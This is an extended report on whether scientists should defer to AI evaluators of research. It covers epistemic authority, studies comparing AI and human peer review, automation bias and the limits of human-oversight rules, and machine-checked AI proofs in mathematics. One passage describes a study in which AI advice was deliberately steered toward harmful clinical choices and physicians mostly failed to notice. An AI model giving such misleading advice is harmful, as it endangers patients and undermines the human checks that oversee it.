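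Suppose a doctor judges 100 findings as true or false and gets 70 right, while an AI system gets 90 right. If they make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 34 findings, and the AI system will be right on 27 of those. If the doctor always deferred to the AI system, she would be right on 90 findings. If she followed her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right on only 80. Overruling the AI system would help only if she was right in more than half of the cases where she overruled it.

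A doctor who sets aside her own reasons might accept an absurd claim. If a reliable system recommended a thousand times the usual dose, she would need her own medical knowledge to see the mistake. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has made a similar objection to Zagzebski's account. Zagzebski can reply that such a recommendation gives the doctor reason to doubt that the system is still an authority. But the doctor can recognise this only if she keeps some of the knowledge that the system's judgment was supposed to replace.

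Hardwig also thinks that laypeople should usually defer, but he allows them to refuse if they have reason to think an expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among equals, who can test one another's arguments. Under the strong assumption, AI judges better than everyone, so even specialists are closer to the layperson's position. It would therefore become more important, as AI improved, to ask who trained a system and what they stood to gain. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) makes the related point that human experts must be responsive to others as well as competent to be trustworthy, because their expertise gives them power they can abuse.

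Deference also creates a problem for human review, because a reviewer who defers no longer provides an independent check. She could avoid this by separating what she believes from what she reports. She might write, "I think the trial's control group was too small," while privately believing that the AI system, as the better judge, was probably right to accept the finding. The journal would still learn what she had noticed.

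### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Zagzebski's account of authority starts from each person's trust in their own faculties and desire for truth. She argues that consistency requires them to extend some of that trust to other people, who have the same faculties and desire. An AI system may have neither. But the part of her account that matters most here is whether deferring would lead the doctor to the truth more often, and a good enough track record could still give her reason to think it would.

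Marchal and colleagues at Google set aside the dispute over whether AI systems really have beliefs. They call a system an epistemic agent if it can pursue goals such as acquiring knowledge without sustained human input, and if its actions shape what other people and systems come to know. Whatever its inner workings, such an agent would deserve trust if it was demonstrably competent, if people could challenge its conclusions and show them to be wrong, and if it reliably behaved honestly and admitted what it didn't know.

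Meeting these conditions takes much more than a high test score. The agent should be able to present its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting studies, and state what would show its conclusion to be wrong. It should also separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, which Marchal and colleagues say current models frequently confuse. If AI surpassed human knowledge in some field, evaluators could no longer rely on comparing its answers with known ones, so they would have to judge whether its reasoning was plausible, testable and consistent.

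That last step makes it harder to treat the AI system as an authority in Zagzebski's sense, because someone has to judge the reasoning, and a doctor who had stopped using her own reasons would struggle to do so. Another AI system could judge it instead, but Marchal and colleagues themselves list the loss of human peer review among the dangers of AI-dominated research.

*The epistemic cost of opacity* (2025) raises a different objection, about individual cases. It argues that a doctor who uses a reliable but opaque AI system may not know that a particular output is right, if knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been false. She knows that the system usually works, but can't tell whether her patient is one of the exceptions. A human specialist can fail on exceptional cases too, but may notice that something is odd and say so. An AI system could do much of this by giving accurate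 confidence estimates, so the objection is strongest against systems that give no warning when they are likely to be wrong.

The philosophers Baron and Fan disagree about whether a good record is enough to make it appropriate to trust an unexplainable AI system. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) argues that Baron's case for trusting such systems is stronger than Fan allows, but does not settle the matter. Part of the dispute is about what "trust" means. A hospital could accept that an AI system's record justifies using it and still deny that it owes the system what it owes a conscientious colleague, such as the benefit of the doubt after a mistake.

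### AI systems as members of the scientific community

Suppose a kidney specialist reaches a conclusion by combining her own evidence with a pharmacologist's and a statistician's. Hardwig suggests that in such cases, either the specialist knows the conclusion without having all the evidence for it, or only the community knows it.

The second description keeps the idea that a knower has the evidence and understands the claim. But if an AI system replaces the statistician, and no person can follow its work, the human community no longer has all the evidence. One solution is to count the AI system as a member of that community. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) instead proposes accepting that scientific knowledge can be deeply opaque. It draws on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge does not simply consist of what individuals know, and concludes that AlphaFold's predictions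 can be scientific knowledge.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that even if AI systems became members of the community, the systems' understanding would not be human understanding. This looks true by definition, but they also give a reason to care about the difference. Understanding serves human ends only if people have it, and people can't pass it on if it stays inside a system that can't share it with them.

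An AI system adds to human understanding only if people can learn what it has found, whether or not a university calls it a colleague. A brilliant surgeon who joined a hospital where nobody else spoke her language would be a full member of staff, and patients would benefit from her operations, but her colleagues would learn little about why she operated as she did. A good interpreter could solve the problem without changing her status. If some of an AI system's findings are too complex for any person to grasp, calling it a colleague won't help people understand them.

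This reply will not persuade someone who thinks understanding is equally valuable wherever it exists. They could say that science would lose nothing if AI systems understood the world better than people ever have. Heidari and Mohseni leave open whether AI systems might one day have ends of their own that science should serve.

Admitting AI systems to the community would also change what agreement among its members means. If a developer could add 1,000 copies of one system, their agreement might provide little more evidence than a single opinion because they would share the same blind spots. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents could create a false consensus by producing material that appears to come from many independent sources. The community would therefore need rules for deciding which AI systems to count separately.

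### What would change each side's mind

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could investigate. Ortmann's view depends on people being able to establish reliability in advance. One good method is blind prediction, which *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress* (Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues, 2025) discusses for computational biology. Organisers ask for predictions of results that the predictors have not seen. They tested AlphaFold2 this way, on proteins whose shapes had not been published. If AI systems passed such tests and then often failed on the same kind of problem in ordinary use, Ortmann's supporters would have to demand more than a good test record. If the systems stayed accurate for years, and their confidence estimates were low for the answers they got wrong, critics would find it harder to call reliance on them blind.

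An experiment could also test how much questioning a source helps specialists spot false findings. Researchers could give specialists a mixture of true and false findings, some from human teams and some from AI systems, and let half the specialists question the source. *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* warns that AI can produce plausible defences as well as plausible papers, and suggests testing how a claim stands up to changed assumptions, contradictory evidence and failed replications. If questioning human authors exposed many more false findings than questioning AI systems did, that would support the critics. If questioning made little difference with either, being able to question human experts would be a weaker reason to prefer them.

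Evidence about accountability would matter most to Koskinen. Her objection would be weaker if developers regularly explained their systems' failures, corrected them and accepted the consequences, as Peters thinks they can. It would be stronger if investigations into harmful findings usually showed that the developer had followed every accepted procedure and still could not explain what had gone wrong.

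None of this would change Heidari and Mohseni's minds, because they already assume that AI is more reliable than people. They would need evidence that relying on AI doesn't weaken human understanding. Researchers could test this by comparing young biologists trained before AlphaFold2 became widely available with those trained after. Both groups would work without AI to explain why a protein folds as it does and to find the mistakes in a faulty prediction. If those trained after did just as well, Heidari and Mohseni would have less reason to treat dependence on AI as different from dependence on a colleague.

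## Do human reviewers improve on AI evaluation?

The calculation that favoured an independent human check assumed that a reviewer would catch 30% of the false findings an AI evaluator had accepted, cutting them from 46 to about 32. That 30% was invented. If real reviewers catch hardly any of these false findings, or discard many true ones, the argument from independence fails, and defenders of human review would have to rely mainly on reasons that don't depend on its results.

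Few studies have tested whether adding a person to an AI evaluator produces better evaluations than the AI alone. Most have compared AI reviews with human ones, or people who had AI's help with people who didn't. Neither shows whether the person improves on the AI. Someone who writes worse reviews than the AI could still notice something it missed. A reviewer could also do much better with AI's help than without it, yet make the AI's decisions worse by overruling them.

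### Which reviews people prefer

In late 2025 the AAAI conference, a large meeting of AI researchers, added one AI review to every paper that reached its full review stage. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. The AI reviews were labeled as such, and they did not include scores or replace any human reviewers.

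Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one human or AI review on a five-point scale. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader hadn't considered (0.61 points). But respondents also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues, contained more technical errors and gave more unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews assessed novelty and significance poorly.

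The respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors may judge a review more generously when it comes without a score.

King and Worthington's comparison, which AI won on every measure, had a different weakness. According to Times Higher Education, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an equivalent for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair and chose the AI review every time. Three former journal editors compared 10 of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

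Musgrave, drawing partly on a review he had Claude Opus 5.5 write, objects that none of these judges saw the papers. Someone who hasn't read a paper can't easily tell whether a serious flaw described in a review is real or made up. Musgrave adds that King and Worthington ran no placebo test to separate form from substance. They could, for example, have had an AI system rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing the criticisms, then checked whether the judges liked the rewritten versions better.

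A small comparison at the medical journal The BMJ had a similar result to the larger ones. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had one editor rate 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions. For identifying strengths and weaknesses, the AI reviews averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the human reviews 2.70. These are preliminary results from older models, and the full study will cover 200 submissions.

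High ratings can go with poor results. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems that write surveys of a research field. One system's surveys were rated higher for content than another's, at 4.42 to 4.20 out of 5. But when a language model tried to answer questions using only the surveys, the first system's surveys scored 1.97 out of 10 and the second's scored 3.19. Readers' preference for a review is good evidence that they find it clear or helpful, which matters if the aim is to help authors improve a draft. But a journal deciding which findings to accept needs to know whether the review's criticisms are true.

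### Agreement with human verdicts

Yamada and colleagues compared the decisions of The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer with those of a real conference. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of papers the conference accepted that the reviewer also accepted and the share it rejected that the reviewer also rejected. On papers from 2025, the automated reviewer scored 66%, the same as human committees in the NeurIPS experiment, where two committees judged the same papers.

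The equal scores conceal opposite habits. If a conference had accepted 300 of 1,000 submissions, the published error rates imply these decisions from a second reviewer:

| Second reviewer | Accepts, of the 300 accepted | Accepts, of the 700 rejected | Accepts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 144 | 119 | 263 |
| Automated reviewer | 249 | 364 | 613 |

The automated reviewer would accept more than twice as many papers. That difference would matter a great deal to a journal worried about false findings, but the 66% figure does not show it.

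A deeper problem with measuring agreement is that the human verdicts are themselves unreliable. Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who compared the criticisms in human and AI reviews of Nature-family papers, note that when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one rejected about half of those the other accepted. Suppose a committee is right about 75 papers out of 100. A perfect evaluator would agree with it on only 75, while one that copied it would agree on all 100 and be wrong about 25. An evaluator that agreed on 80 could be right about as many as 95 papers, if it disagreed only where the committee was wrong, or as few as 55, if it disagreed only where the committee was right.

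Agreement on particular criticisms also doesn't show that the criticisms are correct. Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that the points GPT-4 raised about papers in Nature journals overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31% on average, while two human reviewers' points overlapped by 29%.

Checking an AI model against a human source can mislead when the source is wrong. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the chemist Sebastian Pios was using an AI model to predict boiling points when he noticed that its predictions kept differing from a widely used reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the errors were in the database. A test based on agreement with the database would have counted the model's correct predictions as errors, and it took a person with access to other evidence to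 find out which was right.

### Errors found

Known errors provide a better test because the answers are already established. In Jayaram and colleagues' test, Google's tool found nearly 90% of the errors, but with only 29 errors, the true rate could easily differ by 10 percentage points. The test also didn't compare the tool with human reviewers. All 29 errors came from papers that were later corrected or retracted, so the test, like any test that uses known errors, left out those that nobody has noticed.

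In surveys of authors who tried the tool, 35.4% of respondents at ICML and 11.6% at STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, said it had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Authors have little reason to say that a sound proof is broken, so many of these gaps were probably real. But many of the same authors doubted that the feedback was mostly factual, so a person who knew the paper still had to separate the real errors from false alarms.

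GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a preprint in which 15 AI models checked the same flawed reports of clinical trials that 607 human reviewers had assessed for a 2008 study. The reviewers found 27% of the planted flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest model found more than half. The computer scientist Nihar Shah calls the comparison somewhat unfair because a model doesn't stop searching. Nobody had told the reviewers to list every flaw, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper.

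That probably explains only part of the gap. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Current AI systems are very likely better than ordinary reviewers at finding known types of flaw in a written report. The number of flaws they find doesn't show whether they also raise more false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to everything would find every planted flaw.

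AI's catch rate also depends on the kind of flaw. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers, and the AAAI system found 64% of them. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. No human reviewers took the test. One language model planted the errors and another judged whether the reviews had found them, so the test may underrepresent flaws that language models tend to overlook.

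### Whether the criticisms were true

Kim, Yoon and colleagues came closest to measuring whether ordinary review comments are true. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a composite of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Two other models scored about the same as those human reviewers.

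The details are less favourable to AI. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but scored well because their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. They were limited to five criticisms, which may also have helped them, because the human reviewers averaged almost nine and may have included more minor points. The AI criticisms came in a fixed format with quotations, so the raters could probably guess that AI had written them.

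Most of the incorrect AI criticisms came from a poor grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers and their supplements, or treating minor issues as major ones. A specialist could correct at least the first and last of these errors. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, so AI and human reviewers each had something to add. Nature-family journals had published all 82 papers, so the results are better evidence of how well AI criticises good research than of how well it spots false findings.

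### People working with AI

Earlier research suggests that adding a person often worsens the results. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to reduce accuracy on decisions and improve results when the task was to create something, such as a text. It also improved results where people had outperformed the AI, and worsened them where the AI had done better.

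One would expect this pattern if people are poor at knowing when to overrule a machine. Reviewing mostly involves making decisions, so the average result is evidence against human review wherever AI already judges better than people. But the pooled experiments used older AI systems on many kinds of task, few of which resembled assessing a new research finding.

A trial that Wang and colleagues cite is closer to scientific review. It compared how well teams without AI, AI-assisted teams and AI-led teams could assess the reproducibility of published social science. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams, but no better than the teams without AI. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the poor result for AI-led teams may be out of date. The finding that people did no better with AI assistance is harder to dismiss, because a better assistant helps only if people use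 it well.

Two randomised trials at live conferences tested AI as an aid to reviewers. The first covered more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, where an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found them more informative. James Zou, one of the trial's researchers, concludes in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that people still need to make the judgment calls. The trial supports his claim about spotting gaps more directly than his claim about judgment.

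Kim, Deng and colleagues ran the other trial themselves, at ICML 2026. They barred some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge papers. The conference accepted about 27% of papers under each policy, and average scores differed by 0.01. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and the senior reviewers overseeing the process rated these reviews very slightly higher.

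The trial does not show that AI makes no difference to reviewing, because it compared policies rather than actual use of AI. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, as did 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. If these answers are representative, only 69% of reviewers used AI because of the policy, so the comparison would understate any effect of AI on those reviewers by about a third. The trial also can't show whether either group made better decisions, because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance.

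### Automation bias

A human check is much less useful if the reviewer goes along with the AI verdict. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and gave them suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

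Doctors remain vulnerable to bad advice from newer systems. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* (Hudes) describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians considered written cases from neurological intensive care. When researchers had deliberately steered the AI advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made that choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. Ordinary mistakes might be easier to catch than advice designed to mislead, and a doctor at a bedside has more information than a written case provides. But the study suggests that people can follow an AI system into serious errors without noticing.

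Reviewers' own accounts of their independence are hard to rely on. In the AAAI survey, only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Most of the others may have judged for themselves, but someone who had absorbed a mistaken criticism without realising it would give the same answer.

In the batch of 1,000, automation bias would make the human check much less effective. Suppose the reviewer would have caught 30% of the 46 false findings that the AI evaluator accepted, but she misses half of that 30% because she sees the AI's approval first. About 39 false findings would remain instead of 32. A journal could reduce the problem by asking for her judgment before showing her the AI verdict, but she would then have to examine the paper from scratch, which would take up most of the time that AI was supposed to save.

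### Rules that require human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee automated decisions. Drawing on evidence like this, he argues that people can't do what the policies ask of them, so the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. This reassures the public but does little to protect them if the official usually follows the algorithm.

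A journal could do the same by promising that a human editor approves every AI review. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the people overseeing it could do their job, before the public or its representatives approved the plan. A journal following this rule would test its human reviewers on false findings that its AI evaluator had accepted, and publish the results.

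The ICML trial also shows a more basic problem, that reviewers may not follow the rules. Some ignored the ban, and 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it prohibited, often because of their workload or because they weren't sure what it allowed. A conference that relied on the permissive policy to ensure that humans made the judgments would have had less human judgment than its organizers believed.

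Green's argument is about bad oversight, and a defender of human review can accept all of it. It implies that having a human reviewer is no evidence that an evaluation is safe, but not that an AI evaluator would do better without one.

### Where a person helps and where a person hurts

Expert judgment made a clear difference in two case studies in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

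The people who knew the question best rejected the research even though the engineering was competent. But these were only two cases, and few journals could find reviewers who had already done the same research. The original authors might also have favoured their own approach. An AI evaluator might have rejected the results too. The automated judge in the *Into the Unknown* experiment rejected most of the AI-written papers it examined.

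On present evidence, a specialist is most likely to improve accuracy when she judges open-ended research, applies the unwritten conventions of a subfield, or assesses how new and significant a paper is. She can also sort an AI evaluator's objections into real problems and false alarms. The strict evaluator described earlier rejected 90 of the 100 false findings but also 180 of the 900 true ones. If a specialist rechecked those 270 rejections and restored 80% of the true findings and, by mistake, 10% of the false ones, the record would gain 144 true findings and 9 false ones. She would have read 270 papers instead of 1,000. The rates are invented, but rechecking only the rejections is a better use of her time than checking everything, provided she can tell a false alarm from a real flaw.

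A human reviewer often can't spot standard flaws in clinical trials unaided. If she would notice only about a quarter of them, letting her dismiss an AI system's objection because she sees no problem would put flawed trials back into the record. She should have to show that the objection is mistaken, for example by pointing to the page that describes how patients were assigned to treatments. Human review also makes evaluation less accurate when a reviewer with a worse record than the AI evaluator can overrule it at will, and it adds almost nothing when she reads the AI verdict first and agrees with it.

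### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies reveals how many of the errors that a current AI evaluator accepts a person would catch. Finding out would take a collection of findings whose truth researchers had established by other means, such as repeated experiments, including many false ones that AI systems had produced. The experimenters would assign each finding at random to one of four kinds of review:

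- the AI evaluator alone
- the evaluator and a second AI system built differently
- the evaluator and a specialist who gives her judgment before seeing its verdict
- the evaluator and a specialist who sees its verdict first

They would count the false findings accepted and the true ones rejected, and measure the cost. The second AI system matters because almost any extra check might help, and a journal needs to know whether a person helps more than another machine would. Comparing the two groups of specialists would show how much automation bias there is.

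Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most of those so far. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of false findings needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of false findings that the AI evaluator accepts on its own, and p₂ is the share that still gets through when a person also reviews them. With the batch's figures of 46% and 32%, each group needs about 190 false findings. If automation bias raised p₂ to 39%, each group would need nearly 800, while the Google test used 29 errors in all.

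Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) plan trials of this general kind in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*. They began with 59 papers that experts paid by The Unjournal had already evaluated. They intend to move on to papers whose human evaluations are not yet public, so that the AI system can't have seen those evaluations, and to test human and AI reviewers in combination. They also plan to check which journals eventually publish the papers, but acknowledge that where a paper is published is not the same as its true quality.

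Judgments of importance are harder to test because there are no agreed right answers to compare them with. Researchers could ask people and AI systems to predict which findings others will still be using in ten years, then check the predictions at that point. If AI predicted better, editors would have good reason to consult it, though its predictions would not show whose needs should come first.

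## Mathematics as a test case: results that are verified but not understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code, far more than anyone could read. The next day, mathematicians who had run the code through several checking programs certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. They added that they looked forward to others explaining the proof's new ideas.

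In most fields, people review a finding partly to check whether it is true, so it is hard to tell which other reasons for review matter. In mathematics, a machine can do that check alone, so any remaining reason for people to examine a proof must be something other than catching mistakes.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean's language, she defines a number n as even if n = 2k for some whole number k. She then states the theorem and argues that if the two numbers are 2j and 2k, their sum is 2(j + k), which is even because j + k is a whole number. Lean accepts each step because it follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. If she had mistakenly written the sum as 2jk, Lean would have rejected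 that step.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes the two parts of the program that do this. The large part translates what the student wrote, including her shortcuts, into very simple logical steps. The small part, called the kernel, checks them one at a time. If the large part mistranslates a proof, the kernel should reject the result, so mathematicians mainly have to trust the kernel.

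Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's has had some. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the Riemann proof through several of these checkers. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The checkers also work very differently from the AI system that wrote the code. A second language model might miss the same errors as Claude, but a kernel applies fixed rules, so a fluent argument cannot affect its result.

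### What the checker cannot check

Suppose the student had carelessly allowed k to be any number, including a fraction. Then every whole number would be even, including 7, because 7 = 2 × 3.5. Lean would still accept her theorem, since it follows from her definition. Only someone who knows what "even" is supposed to mean would notice that the theorem was no longer about even numbers.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), warns that people need to run some tests before they rely on Lean code that an AI system wrote. There are four things to establish:

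- the formal statement is the right one
- the code compiles without errors
- the code proves that statement and not a similar one
- the proof does not exploit a flaw in Lean

Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs people who understand the subject. It was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted and Alpöge had not written. A new theorem about a newly invented object may depend on dozens of unvetted definitions, some written by the same AI system as the proof.

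So people still have a much smaller job in verification. They can leave 17 million lines to the machine if they read the statement and its definitions very carefully.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977 that relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could. Heidari and Mohseni recount that mathematicians debated whether the two had proved the theorem or merely shown that it was true.

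The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem was not a proof in the usual sense. A mathematician can normally work through a proof and see that the conclusion follows, but nobody could do that with the cases the computer checked. People believed that part because they had reason to trust the machine, much as they might believe the result of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by "proof". Paul Teller replied in 1980 that working through a proof is only how people find out whether they have one, so a new way of checking proofs doesn't change what a proof is.

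Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands. Alpöge's proof falls somewhere in between. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he guided the work towards the right approach before Claude left him behind.

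Human checking has also failed to settle whether a proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Xataka reports that 12 referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then had a computer check the whole argument, a project that ran from 2003 to 2014. Such a check provides what Hales values in mathematics, which he describes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) as its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation.

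In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), William Thurston argued that the mathematician's job is to help people understand mathematics. He attributed the unease about the four-colour proof to a wish for understanding rather than doubt about the theorem. He also recalled that early in his career he proved so many results about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians began to leave the field because they thought he would soon finish it. His theorems were correct, but fewer people remained to understand them. He later put more effort into helping others learn to think about his subjects as he did.

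### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

An AI system can now produce theorems much faster than Thurston could. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation that gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and promised to keep earlier versions public when it made corrections.

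Buzzard estimates that around 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. Three of the other 400 or so have since been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it counts only errors that somebody has found, so the true error rate may be much higher. By mid-November nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on the papers with Lean code.

News reports disagreed about whether the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed them, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should also treat OpenAI's claim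 that single prompts produced the proofs as unverified until others can use the model. No proof checker can establish how the model found the proofs, but anyone can check whether a proof is correct without knowing where it came from.

The result that attracted most attention was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. The location of these zeros limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is at most about

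x^θ

ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10^80, that would be about 10^40 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. OpenAI's "quasi-Riemann" result puts θ at 7/8, which gives 10^70. This is a far weaker limit, but mathematicians had never been able to prove any fixed limit below 1. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the New York Times, in a report that appears as Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

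Experts could follow this proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it finds hidden connections between old concepts rather than introducing new ones, using techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn helped to develop. Both have been working with other number theorists to understand it. kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* reports that OpenAI also released a manuscript that people had edited for readability, with the slightly weaker limit of 11/12. On 22 October Dunn said he believed that version was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

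### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had tried to set standards for such results before most of the results existed. In June 2026 a working group of 16, mostly academics, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It names five values of mathematical research and a threat that AI poses to each.

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
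| Proofs give certainty and show why a conclusion is true | AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments, and formal versions may not match what people meant |
| Authors take credit for their results and responsibility for their correctness | AI models draw on published work without citing it properly |
| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary tools | Careers may come to reward the use of AI, at the expense of people who lack access or object to it |
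| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, before proper evaluation and to suit the market |
| Mathematicians develop understanding and judgment, and direct their own research | Research may shift to problems that suit automation, and understanding may be lost for good |

Under the declaration, responsibility for a proof's correctness and for its citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", and nobody should give an AI system credit. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Alper and colleagues would let professional bodies require that any AI-generated proof come with a human description of its central argument and, where appropriate, formal verification.

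The declaration describes AI as it was in May 2026. Its first threat is already smaller for proofs that pass all of Buzzard's tests, but its fourth has grown. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof by posting a four-page note and the code on his own website. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he first asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to make news with its stock market debut.

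The clearest disagreement is about authorship. When OpenAI presented ten earlier results, it expressed respect for the declaration's signatories but argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. It still took responsibility for the proofs' correctness, separating credit from responsibility, which usually go together in mathematics. This seems more honest than naming an author who contributed none of the ideas, but a paper without an author would still need a named mathematician to answer for it.

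Others could object to how the declaration weighs speed against its other values. Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to consider whether preserving those values is worth delaying results. Someone who shares Hales's priorities might reply that once a proof has passed the checks, holding it back keeps a reliable theorem from people who could use it. Alpöge admitted that he was releasing a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. If he had waited, nobody else could have started to explain it in the meantime.

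Supporters of formal proof also disagree about how quickly to formalise mathematics. Some AI enthusiasts want to formalise all of it now, as a legacy for future generations. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathise with the aim but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

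### Verified findings and understood findings

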